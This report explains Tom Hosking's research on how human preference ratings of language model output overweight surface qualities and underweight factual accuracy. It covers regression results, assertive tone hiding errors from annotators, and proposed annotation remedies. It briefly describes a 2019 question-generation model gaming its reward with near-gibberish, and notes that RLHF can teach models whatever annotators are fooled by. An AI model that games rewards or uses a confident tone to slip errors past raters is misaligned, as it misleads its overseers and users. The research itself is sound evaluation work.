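# Tom Hosking on evaluating language models beyond a single preference score

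## What Hosking argues and what a preference score is

Tom Hosking is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He argues that people's overall ratings of language model output measure quality less well than his field has assumed. A response can please its reader without being very useful, and a single overall score doesn't distinguish pleasing responses from useful ones. Hosking made this case with Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, both of the AI company Cohere, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). He presented it to a wider audience in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* (2024), an article for Prolific, the platform they used to recruit annotators for the study.

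Hosking came to the subject from text generation. He wrote a master's dissertation under Sebastian Riedel at University College London, worked at several startups and as a quantitative trader, and then did a doctorate under Mirella Lapata at the University of Edinburgh, during which he was a research intern at Cohere. His thesis, *Learning Weakly Structured Representations for Text-to-Text Generation* (2024), is mostly about how models should represent sentences internally, but it also discusses evaluation at length. He is a co-author of *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name. A later paper by Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), came from Princeton University and Cohere, so he appears to work at Cohere now.

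### How people's verdicts become a score

To collect a preference score, researchers show a person a prompt and one or more responses, and ask how good the responses are. This person, called an annotator, is often a crowdworker, someone without specialist training who does paid tasks online. The annotator either gives a rating, which is a number on a fixed scale, or makes a pairwise choice by picking the better of two responses. In this report, "preference score" covers both, since each is a single human judgement of how good a response is overall. Hosking's study used overall ratings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) and let annotators decide what mattered. Annotators rated each response separately but saw two at a time because, as Hosking explains, people find it much easier to settle on a number when they have something to compare against.

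For a long time the field had little need for such a broad question. A program that sorted film reviews into positive and negative was either right or wrong about each one. Researchers could score a translation with BLEU, a formula that counts how many short runs of words in the output also occur in a reference text written by a person. Such formulas were always crude, since adding the word "not" barely changes the overlap but may reverse the meaning. But they were easy to compute, and each task had reference texts to compare against.

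Comparing output with reference answers works poorly for large language models for two reasons. The models take on almost any task a user can describe, including, as Hosking notes, tasks nobody has thought of yet, so no set of reference answers can cover them all. Their output is also often better than the references, in which case closeness to a reference no longer indicates quality. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the same year as Hosking's paper, adds that automatic metrics often miss toxic, inaccurate or unhelpful text. Asking people to judge the output avoided these problems with one question that fits every task. Hosking calls the assumption behind this approach pretty reasonable, since anyone who wants models to be useful to people might well start by asking people.

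Developers also use the same scores to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts the score a person would give. Then they have the language model produce responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. They use a reward model because training involves far more responses than annotators could read. Any bias in the scores therefore becomes part of what the language model learns to do, as well as misleading people who read evaluation results.

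Some developers also replace the human annotator with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares responses. Hosking's paper and article are about human annotators and do not cover LLM judges.

### Separate criteria in Hosking's earlier work

Before 2023 Hosking mostly worked on narrower systems, and he asked annotators about several qualities separately. The earliest example, which anticipates his later argument, is *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* (Hosking and Riedel, 2019). They worked with a model that takes a passage with a marked answer and writes the matching question. They then tuned the model using reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. One reward measured how well a question-answering system could recover the answer from the generated question, and another measured how probable the wording was under a language model.

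Tuning on the two rewards together improved both measures. Hosking and Riedel then had crowdworkers rate 300 generated questions from 1 to 5, once for fluency and once for relevance to the passage. Fluency had fallen from 3.34 to 3.05 and relevance from 3.12 to 2.75, while questions written by people scored 4.67 and 4.72. When the question-answering reward was the only one, the model produced "who in anglicans ?", which is barely English but leads the question-answering system to the right place in the passage. Hosking and Riedel concluded that a high reward did not guarantee a good question, even though good questions would usually earn one. They used human ratings as the standard for judging the rewards in 2019, but four years later Hosking was asking whether human ratings are also a proxy.

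His work on paraphrasing shows what separate criteria can reveal. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence and changes its wording. These aims conflict, because an exact copy preserves the meaning perfectly but is useless as a paraphrase. In *Hierarchical Sketch Induction for Paraphrase Generation*, Hosking, Tang and Lapata (2022) showed crowdworkers a sentence with paraphrases from two systems. The crowdworkers chose between the two paraphrases three times, judging which better preserved the meaning, which differed more from the original and which was more fluent. On each criterion, a system gained a point when they picked it and lost a point when they picked its rival. Its score was the average over 300 sentences with three ratings each. Hosking's thesis reports this comparison with a large language model, Mistral 7B, included. The figures below are percentages, and zero means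 that crowdworkers picked a system as often as they picked its rivals.

| System | Meaning kept | Wording changed | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE (a standard baseline) | +27 | −29 | +15 |
| Latent BoW (an earlier system) | −18 | +9 | −24 |
| Mistral 7B | +19 | −2 | +18 |
| Separator (Hosking's 2021 system) | −25 | +24 | −9 |
| Calypso (Hosking's 2022 system) | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The VAE, Separator and Calypso have similar averages across the first two columns (−1, −0.5 and −0.5), but they behave differently. The VAE hardly rewrites anything, Separator rewrites freely but loses the meaning, and Calypso is middling at both rewriting and keeping the meaning. Someone choosing among them needs the separate columns, since the right choice depends on what the paraphrases are for. Arvan and Parde (2024) repeated the 2022 human evaluation in *ReproHum #0712-01* and got results close to the original.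 The judgements are therefore repeatable, but they could still be wrong if both groups of annotators shared a bias.

Hosking's annotators compared two systems' summaries of hotel and product reviews on accuracy, on detail, and on coherence and fluency, and then said which summary was better overall. He therefore collected an overall preference alongside criteria that might explain it. He also found a flaw in prevalence, an automatic measure of the same summaries. Prevalence uses a model that judges whether one text supports another, and counts how many of the input reviews support each sentence of a summary. The sentence "The rooms are clean and comfortable" scored 72% when used as the summary of every hotel in a dataset, while summaries written by people scored 44%. A bland sentence is easy to support, and prevalence took no account of whether the summary would help anyone choose a hotel.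 Hosking proposed a modified version that corrects for this.

Hosking explains in the thesis that he collected a preference on each criterion separately because the ideal balance between them is unknown and probably depends on the application. He left the weighing to whoever uses the system. He calls evaluating generated text extremely challenging, and acknowledges in a footnote that a colleague, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, was right to warn him of this in 2019, before he began.

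None of these lists of criteria transfers to a general model, because a criterion that suits one task can be wrong for another. A paraphrase is supposed to change the wording, which would be a fault in a quotation. It makes sense to check whether a summary of hotel reviews reflects the balance of opinion among reviewers, but not whether a recipe does. One chatbot may get all of these requests in an afternoon, and researchers cannot write new criteria for each prompt. They settled on a single score because it avoids this problem. For the 2023 study, Hosking and his co-authors looked for a compromise, a list of ten error types general enough to count against a response to any prompt.

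### The argument, step by step

In outline, the reasoning in Hosking and colleagues runs as follows.

1. An annotator who gives one overall score has to trade a response's qualities off against each other, and the score keeps no record of how.
2. Annotators look for shortcuts that make the task easier.
3. Superficial properties, such as fluency and complex language, take less effort to judge than whether a response is true.
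4. Overall scores will therefore tend to follow the superficial properties, which makes them an imperfect proxy for how useful a response is.

The first step is easy to defend. If an annotator gives a 3 both to a well-written answer with a false date and to a clumsy answer that gets everything right, a developer who sees only the scores cannot know what to fix. This would be true even if the annotator were an expert with plenty of time.

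The second and third steps give a reason to think that the scores are biased in a particular direction. For the claim about shortcuts, Hosking and colleagues cite research from 2010 on the quality of work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The claim about effort is mostly common sense. Anyone can notice bad grammar while reading, but checking a date means looking it up, and a crowdworker has little reason to do that.

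The strength of this argument depends on the annotators. People who know the topic, or whose pay depends on catching mistakes, might check the date, and then the fourth step would not follow. Hosking and his co-authors seem to agree, since they suggest a curated pool of trained and incentivized annotators as one remedy. So the first three steps make it likely that ordinary crowdworkers lean towards surface qualities, but they don't establish how strongly, and the effect might be slight. Finding out requires measuring how much a false statement lowers a response's overall rating, which the 2023 study set out to do.

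The two complaints call for different remedies. If the problem is lost information, developers can ask annotators more questions, such as whether the response is fluent, relevant and true, but if annotators judge by the surface, more questions may not help, because the same hurried readers will answer them. Hosking accordingly asks first whether preference scores cover everything that people want from a model's output, and then, if they do not, whether more granular ratings are any more trustworthy. His answer to the second question is less encouraging than his earlier work might suggest, since he found that an assertive tone makes annotators less likely to spot factual errors even when they are looking for them.

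### What Hosking does not claim

The paper's title suggests a stronger claim than its text supports. In their conclusion, Hosking and colleagues write that "human evaluation is necessary," and they describe its results as "useful but imperfect proxies" for what developers want. They also report that preference scores cover the errors they looked at fairly well, with the worrying exception of factual accuracy. Hosking's thesis, which he finished after the paper, goes further and calls human evaluation the best way of measuring model performance, a paragraph after citing his own findings on how annotators make mistakes. These positions are consistent because the best available method can still be biased, and his results on automatic metrics had given him little reason to prefer those.

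Hosking does treat preferences as informative. Conklin and colleagues, with Hosking as second author, measured how much information about human preferences the internal representations of 47 language models contain. Models with more of this information did better on standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.76, so what people prefer is related to ability in some way. This is consistent with preferences being an imperfect proxy, but the correlation cannot show whether they give enough weight to factual accuracy.

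Hosking and colleagues say that they analysed only the annotation process, and that reward models and learning algorithms may add their own biases. Hosking would like developers to replace the single score with more direct measures of usefulness, for instance under real-world conditions. Neither the paper nor the article describes how to do this.

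## Which errors overall ratings miss

To measure how much a false statement lowers a rating, Hosking and colleagues had separate groups of crowdworkers rate a set of responses overall and record the errors in each one. They then used a regression to estimate how far ratings fell when a given error was present.

### Ten errors and two groups of annotators

For each of the ten general error types, an annotator says whether the response has the fault:

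- harm: it is unsafe or likely to offend
- fluency: it has grammatical or spelling mistakes
- scope: it gives opinions as if it were a person, or offers to do something a chatbot cannot do, such as make a phone call
- repetition: it repeats an item or a phrase
- refusal: it turns down a reasonable request
- formatting: it ignores the format or length that the prompt asked for
- relevance: it goes off topic
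- factuality: it makes a false statement, whatever the prompt said
- inconsistency: it misstates or alters information from the prompt
- contradiction: it contradicts itself

The list started from a 2023 study in which Fangyuan Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers and experts to rate long answers and justify their scores. Hosking and his co-authors left out reasons they found too subjective, such as whether an answer was easy to understand. They also drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Factuality corresponds to his rule against saying false things, and repetition to his rule against saying more than necessary. The researchers included refusal because it matters to people who use language models in real products.

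Each prompt asked for a summary of a news article, an Amazon product description based on a title and specifications, or an answer to a how-to question from WikiHow. Four models available in 2023 responded: MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Cohere's Command. The reference text that came with each prompt, such as a professional's summary of the article, served as a fifth response. This made 900 responses, 180 from each source.

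Annotators saw each response four times, each time paired with a response from a different source. Hosking and colleagues averaged the overall ratings from one group of annotators. For the errors marked by a second group, they used the majority answer and counted an even split as half an error. Nobody could work in both groups. Annotators earned 30p for rating a pair and 60p for checking one for errors, and only the error annotators were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. There were 4,440 annotations in total, including quality checks.

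To measure agreement, the researchers collected five duplicate annotations for each of 200 randomly chosen pairs. They used Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when annotators always agree. It ranged from 0.64 for factuality to 0.94 for refusal, which makes sense because refusals are easier to spot than false claims. Hosking and colleagues call these scores good. But AC1 tends to be high when errors are rare, because annotators then agree on most responses just by answering no. Two annotators who each flagged 15% of responses at random would score about 0.66, so the factuality labels could contain a lot of noise.

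### How much each error costs

The regression predicts a response's rating by starting from a baseline and subtracting a fixed weight for each type of error present. If an error has a weight of 0.5, responses with that error should get ratings half a point lower than responses that are the same in the other nine respects. Hosking and colleagues used the Lasso, a type of regression that minimizes half the average squared prediction error plus a penalty, here 0.01 times the sum of the weights. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and an error type that improves the predictions too little gets a weight of exactly zero.

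These are the weights that Hosking and colleagues found, with the share of responses that had each error, averaged over the five sources.

| Error type | Responses with the error | Weight (rating points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.9% | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 2.6% | 0.76 |
| Relevance | 5.2% | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| Factuality | 6.0% | 0.35 |
| Inconsistency | 5.7% | 0.21 |
| Contradiction | 1.6% | 0 |
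| Fluency | 1.1% | 0 |
| Scope | 0.7% | 0 |
| Harm | 0.3% | 0 |

Six of the ten error types contribute to the overall rating. A refusal lowers the rating by almost a full point on the five-point scale, and a factual error lowers it by a little over a third as much. Factuality and inconsistency have the lowest weights of the six, although they were the two most common errors. Hosking thinks it makes sense for refusal to have the highest weight, since it is annoying to ask how to bake a banana cake and get an apology, but he was struck by how high the weight is. He calls the low weight for factuality "quite concerning", because most applications, especially business ones, depend on accuracy.

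Whether 0.35 is too low depends on how serious the errors were. A refusal gives the user nothing, while a how-to guide with one wrong measurement may still be mostly useful. A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish that slip from a wholly invented answer. So a factual error may deserve a smaller penalty than a refusal on average, but it is harder to see why it should lower the rating less than a formatting mistake or a repeated phrase.

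The weight for refusal also depends on the prompts, which in this study were all harmless requests. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a set of pairwise choices in which about 72–73% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were refusals, so refusing made almost no difference to which response people preferred. When most responses are refusals, people often have to choose between two of them.

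Hosking and colleagues tested how stable the weights were by leaving out one error type at a time and running the regression again. The weight for factuality stayed between 0.32 and 0.40, but the weight for inconsistency rose from 0.21 to 0.48 when they left out relevance. This suggests that annotators often marked inconsistency and relevance errors on the same response. *Regularization*, a guide hosted by Portland State University, explains that the Lasso tends to keep one of several overlapping predictors and drop the rest. The low weight for inconsistency may therefore be partly a result of how the regression divided weight between the two errors, so the factuality result is stronger evidence that ratings neglect accuracy.

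### Rare errors and the penalty

The penalty affects rare errors much more than common ones. Hosking and colleagues do not calculate by how much, but their published error rates are enough to work it out. Take an error that occurs in a proportion *p* of responses and is unrelated to the other errors, and suppose that it really lowers ratings by *d* points. Moving its weight closer to *d* improves the predictions, but the improvement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is tiny for a rare error. The penalty for each extra point of weight is always 0.01. The best weight is where the two balance:

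weight = *d* − 0.01 / (*p*(1 − *p*)), or zero if this is negative.

The weight for factuality, with *p* at 6.0%, is about 0.18 points too low. The weight for refusal, with *p* at 1.9%, is about 0.54 points too low. Adding these amounts back gives a drop in the overall rating of roughly 0.53 points for a factual error and 1.49 for a refusal, so the gap between them grows from 0.60 to 0.96. The true shrinkage is a little larger than the formula gives, because tied votes counted as half an error and so made the labels vary less. The formula also assumes that Hosking and colleagues ran the regression without first rescaling the labels to give each error type the same spread. The weights support this assumption, since on rescaled labels a weight of 0.95 would mean that a refusal lowers the rating by about seven points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

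For harm, the shrinkage is about 3.6 points. The average rating was 3.65 and the lowest possible is 1, so a harmful response could score at most about 2.65 points below the average. On this calculation, harm would have had a weight of zero even if every annotator had given every harmful response a 1. A scope error could lower a rating by up to 1.5 points and still have a weight of zero, a fluency error by 0.9 and a contradiction by 0.65. So the zeros in the table are not evidence that annotators overlooked these errors. Hosking and colleagues partly recognize this, noting that the four types with no weight were also the rarest and that they would expect harm and fluency to influence ratings. They put all four below 1% of responses, though their own figures for contradiction and fluency are slightly higher.

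### Noisy labels and missing qualities

Noise in the factuality labels has the opposite effect and makes factual errors appear to lower ratings less than they do. Suppose that 80% of the responses flagged for factuality contain a false statement, and that 10% of the unflagged ones do too. The share of responses containing a false statement then differs by only 70 percentage points between the two groups, so the regression would find only 70% of the true effect on ratings. The estimated effect of refusals would shrink much less, because annotators nearly always agreed on the refusal labels.

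To explain the whole gap with refusal, noise would have to hide nearly two-thirds of the rating penalty for a factual error, which seems unlikely. In a later experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that error annotators overlook many factual errors. People who were only giving ratings would therefore have to penalize false statements that others had missed even after being told to look them up. But noise could well account for part of the gap.

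The regression also leaves out the good qualities of a response. In *human-feedback-paper*, their public code and data repository, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo list six more scores that they collected but did not use: detail, clarity, creativity, usefulness, style and confidence. A more detailed response contains more claims that could be wrong. If annotators also reward detail, that would offset some of the penalty for the errors that come with it, so a regression that included detail might give factuality a higher weight.

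### Ratings from people who checked first

The error annotators also gave each response an overall rating after completing the checklist. Hosking and colleagues compared these ratings with those from the group that never saw the checklist. The error annotators' ratings correlated more strongly with the errors in almost every case. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for particular errors primes people, changing what they consider when they judge the whole response.

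This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The error annotators supplied both the labels and the ratings. If one of them wrongly believed a response was false, that person would probably flag it and rate it low, which would raise the correlation without any priming. Comparing the ratings of some error annotators with the labels of others would have been a cleaner test.

The checklist may also have affected how the sources ranked. Among people who only gave ratings, Falcon came first (3.79), followed by MPT (3.76), the reference texts (3.62), the larger Command model (3.59) and the smaller one (3.49). Among people who had checked for errors, MPT came first (3.77) and the reference texts came last (3.50), just behind the two Command models. The reference texts came last only in this second group, although Hosking and colleagues write that they got the lowest overall ratings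 of the five. They also had the highest rate of factuality errors, at 8.3%, which may explain why they did worse with people who had just looked for such errors. However, several of these differences are only a few hundredths of a point and could be due to chance.

### Response length

Ratings rose with response length until repetition became a problem, then fell. Hosking and colleagues connect this to Grice's advice to say as much as is needed and no more. They expected more factual errors in longer responses, which make more claims, but annotators marked more in both short and long responses than in medium-length ones.

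Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a stronger effect of length in PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt and measured twelve features of the text automatically. An increase in length of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The figure was 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and −2.14 for refusals and disclaimers. This is compatible with the large penalty for refusal in Hosking's study, where a weight measures how much one error lowers the rating. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of typical variation, which can be small for a rare feature even if each instance lowers the rating a lot.

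None of the twelve features measures whether a response is true. But participants also rated how factual their preferred response was, and Chen and colleagues found that participants tended to see longer responses as more factual. A reader who takes length as a sign of accuracy could reward a long response for accuracy without checking it.

The same data offer some evidence about why factual errors had so little effect on overall ratings in Hosking's study. Annotators may not have cared about the errors or may not have noticed them, and the regression cannot distinguish the two. Before seeing any responses, PRISM participants rated how important seven qualities were to them. Factuality averaged 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. People may overstate how much they care about truth, but these answers make it more likely that Hosking's annotators failed to notice the errors.

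### Whether another format would help

Hosking's annotators saw responses in pairs but rated each one. Asking them to choose the better of the two might have produced different results. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) took responses from a small model, Alpaca-7B, and collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise choices. For 500 pairs judged by people, they checked whether people also chose the higher-rated response. The two formats disagreed about 60% of the time.

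Most of these disagreements were mild. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising when ratings are whole numbers. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where neither produced a tie. Some of these reversals reflect ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth annotator's choice matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time.

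It is unclear whether people give accuracy more weight when they choose between two responses than when they rate each one. Bansal and colleagues say in their abstract that people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when choosing. In an example later in the paper, however, annotators chose the denser response, while those giving ratings marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also found no real difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, but they had capped all responses at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so lengths could not vary much.

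Developers could instead ask for an overall choice and for choices on separate criteria. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* with 23,404 people recruited through Prolific, where all three researchers work. Each person talked to two models at once, then picked a winner or declared a tie on four criteria and overall. Grok 3 ranked second of 28 models for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style, a difference that an overall choice would hide. On trust, ethics and safety, the criterion that includes reliability, 65% of comparisons were ties, against 10% for the overall choice. People therefore often preferred one model overall without judging either more trustworthy. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been about equally safe, or that conversations on topics people chose themselves did not consistently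 bring these qualities out.

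## Why ratings of separate criteria can also mislead

Asking people to rate each criterion separately helps only if they can judge one criterion without being swayed by the others. A quality check in the first study suggests that they have trouble doing this.

To test whether annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some pairs in which one response was written by the same model for a different prompt, as if a question about baking a cake had been answered with instructions for pruning roses. The annotators were paying attention, and rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time.

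The error annotations on these pairs were less reassuring. A mismatched response ignores the prompt, so annotators should mark it for relevance and inconsistency errors more often, but it is no more likely than any other response to be false. Annotators did mark more relevance and inconsistency errors, and their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting hardly changed. But they also marked more factuality errors and contradictions, although the researchers had told them not to count correct but irrelevant information as either.

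Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a first impression of a response and then find more errors in the ones they dislike. Some annotators may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer", which pruning instructions would be. Either way, the factuality label measured something besides truth. Few ordinary responses miss the prompt this completely, so the effect on them is probably smaller. Still, if annotators in the first study marked factuality errors in responses that were bad for other reasons, those responses would also have had low overall ratings, and the regression's weight of 0.35 for factuality would be too high. Random noise in the labels pushes that weight down.

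### Changing the tone of a response

Hosking and colleagues then tested two suspected confounders, assertiveness and complex language. People may be slower to doubt a claim that sounds confident, and may take jargon as a sign of expertise. Earlier research on speech found similar effects, such as listeners finding non-native speakers less credible.

The researchers varied the style with four preambles, which annotators did not see. They told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar; to be authoritative and persuasive; to use short, simple words, as if for a child; or to use long words and technical terms. A fifth condition, the baseline, used none of these preambles. The four models from the first study and Llama 2 13B Chat produced 1,500 responses, and crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group gave overall ratings, a second marked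 errors, and a third rated how complex and how "assertive and persuasive" each response was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the preambles worked, though simple language also came across as less assertive.

Because a preamble might change how many errors a response actually contains, the three authors checked 300 responses themselves for each error type and used their labels as an estimate of the truth. They left refusals out of the main results because the cautious preamble raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. They report that including refusals does not significantly change the conclusions. The table gives the percentage of responses that each group marked as having an error. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

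| Condition | Factuality: crowd | Factuality: authors | Gap | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: authors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3 | 20.3 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| High assertiveness | 2.2 | 24.6 | 22.3 | 2.6 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Low complexity | 5.1 | 25.0 | 19.9 | 4.1 | 16.7 | 12.6 |
| High complexity | 4.4 | 18.6 | 14.3 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 7.8 |

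Crowdworkers missed most factuality errors even at baseline. The authors found about twice as many factuality errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. But the crowdworkers found less than a third as many in assertive responses as in cautious ones.

Complexity had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers marked factuality errors in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, and Hosking concludes that complexity doesn't seem to bias these judgements. But it may bias judgements of other criteria, since crowdworkers marked repetition in only 3.2% of the complex responses, while the authors marked it in 15.2%.

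### How firm the result is

The authors' percentages rest on few responses. They imply 14 factuality errors among 57 assertive responses and 6 among 48 cautious ones, so a handful of different verdicts would change the picture. The factuality gap was 16.9 points larger for assertive responses than for cautious ones. The crowd percentages seem to cover all the responses in each condition that weren't refusals, or roughly 285 and 228. Treating the four rates as independent, the standard error of the difference is

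√(0.246 × 0.754/57 + 0.125 × 0.875/48 + 0.022 × 0.978/285 + 0.071 × 0.929/228) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the difference is 17 points plus or minus 15. The data are compatible with a very large bias and with one of only two points. For inconsistency the same calculation gives 11 plus or minus 15, which includes zero. The margin for complexity is just as wide, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

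The gap between the authors' and the crowd's error rates also grows with the number of errors there are to miss. If crowdworkers caught a fifth of factuality errors whatever the tone, the gap would still be 10 points for cautious responses and 20 for assertive ones. The crowd would then have marked errors twice as often in assertive responses as in cautious ones, as the authors did, but it marked them only a third as often. The ratio of the two rates is more informative. The crowd's factuality error rate was 57% of the authors' for cautious responses, 21% at baseline and 9% for assertive responses. The first ratio is about six times the last, with a 95% range from roughly 2 to 22. Some of the crowd's marks were probably false alarms, so these ratios are not exact detection rates, but they support Hosking's conclusion better than the gaps do.

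A larger sample would not show whether the authors' own labels were right. Hosking says that they had a vested interest in the study and so checked carefully. That interest is also a reason for caution, because they had a hypothesis and could easily tell the tone of a response from its wording. An independent check would have made the result more convincing, though using authors as annotators is fairly common. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers with human evaluations of longer generated texts. Of the papers that described their annotators, 13% had used their own authors.

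The preambles changed the content of the models' responses as well as the wording. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the two separately. They took a model's explanations of moral judgements about illustrated scenarios, planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in some, and randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording. Each of 800 crowdworkers read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. The crowdworkers flagged 66% of the explanations with an invented detail and 16% of those with no planted error. Confident wording cut the odds of flagging an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, which would lower a two-in-three chance to about 55%.

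This is good evidence that tone alone can suppress criticism. The estimate combines sound and flawed explanations, so confident wording may make people less willing to object in general, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. Either would lead people to report fewer errors in assertive responses, as Hosking's crowdworkers did. However, the material was moral reasoning, and the effect might be weaker when people can check a fact online.

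*When Should I Trust This?*, a 2026 study of chatbots, gives a rough idea of how much signs of confidence affect accuracy ratings of factual answers. People rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 for accuracy on average, and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made a difference of the same size. Still, a confidence label is a direct claim about accuracy, so people have more reason to heed it than an assertive tone.

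### Better annotation

Hosking proposes two kinds of remedy. The first is to improve annotation through fair pay, careful training, precise definitions, several diverse annotators and careful aggregation of their answers. He expects these measures to reduce the problem but not remove it.

Pay alone is unlikely to be enough. The crowdworkers in Hosking's study earned a median of over £13 an hour and still missed most of the factuality errors that the authors found. Paying for accuracy may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People corrected fewer mistakes when they also had to supply the right figure for each one they flagged, which fits Hosking's claim that annotators look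 for shortcuts.

Majority voting may have made crowdworkers look less observant than they were and exaggerated the effect of tone. In the first study, Hosking and colleagues went by the majority of four annotators and counted ties as half an error. They used a similar set-up in the second. This rule works badly when most people overlook a false statement and one person looks it up. If each annotator independently has a 30% chance of catching an error, the rule records only about 22% of errors, and if the chance is 20%, it records about 10%. For facts, it would make more sense to let a single annotator raise an error with evidence and have someone else check it.

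Using experts doesn't remove the need for such a check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The specialists knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests, so they were close to the trained and incentivized annotators Hosking recommends. They judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so they must have misjudged at least 24% of the false ones. Such claims can take hours to verify, much longer than most steps in a how-to guide.

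The specialists did much better as auditors. When an AI agent disagreed with an existing label, it had to submit its evidence, and a specialist decided which case was stronger. Accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9% after four rounds. The agents also improved from round to round, so some of the gain came from better evidence. However, auditors may accept an AI's mistakes, and in Beck's experiment the people most favourable to AI were the most likely to do so.

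Precise definitions address a different source of error. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had three people re-examine samples from a widely used set of preference choices and explain their verdicts. Where the three disagreed, the usual causes were different standards for how good a response had to be (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions that were a matter of taste (28%). Clearer definitions could reduce the first two, but they won't prevent plain mistakes, where someone simply picked the worse response. Such mistakes accounted for only 2% of these disagreements, but for 64% of the cases where the re-examination overturned a label that eight reward models had also rejected.

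The right format also depends on the criterion. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for single sentences. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because the relevance of a sentence depends on the rest of the answer. Judging every sampled sentence took nearly twice as long, though three sentences per answer gave much the same ratings as six. Hosking's annotators judged factuality with one yes-or-no answer per response, which on this evidence was probably the wrong format.

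A poor list of criteria can mislead raters. In a test with two experienced annotators, *RubricBench* (2026) found that people choosing between two responses were right only 61% of the time when they had to follow criteria written by a language model, where guessing would give about 50%. Separate criteria don't always make people more consistent either. Raters of student answers in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) often agreed more about overall performance than about individual criteria. Lower agreement is a drawback, but it is weak evidence about which scores are more accurate, because people who share a bias towards confident writing will also agree with each other.

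Hosking's call for diverse annotators also needs qualifying. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should split annotation into separate dimensions and choose annotators for each according to how their answers will be used. Annotators who judge whether a claim is true are supplying evidence, so they need relevant knowledge. When the question is what the public finds offensive, a representative group matters more than expertise, and averaging away its disagreements would discard part of the answer. On this view, diversity helps measure public opinion but adds little to judgments of truth if the annotators haven't checked the facts.

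It's hard to tell how many researchers have adopted any of these measures. Only about half of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed described the guidelines given to annotators, 29% mentioned pay and 22% described any procedure for ensuring quality. None of the research teams had calculated in advance how many responses they needed to detect an effect.

### Whether annotators have a preference to report

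All of these remedies assume there is something definite to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this for many of the judgements developers collect, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and psychologists have found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

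Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in the PRISM ratings, which run up to 100. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

Some of this variation wasn't random, so adding annotators wouldn't fully solve the problem. In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

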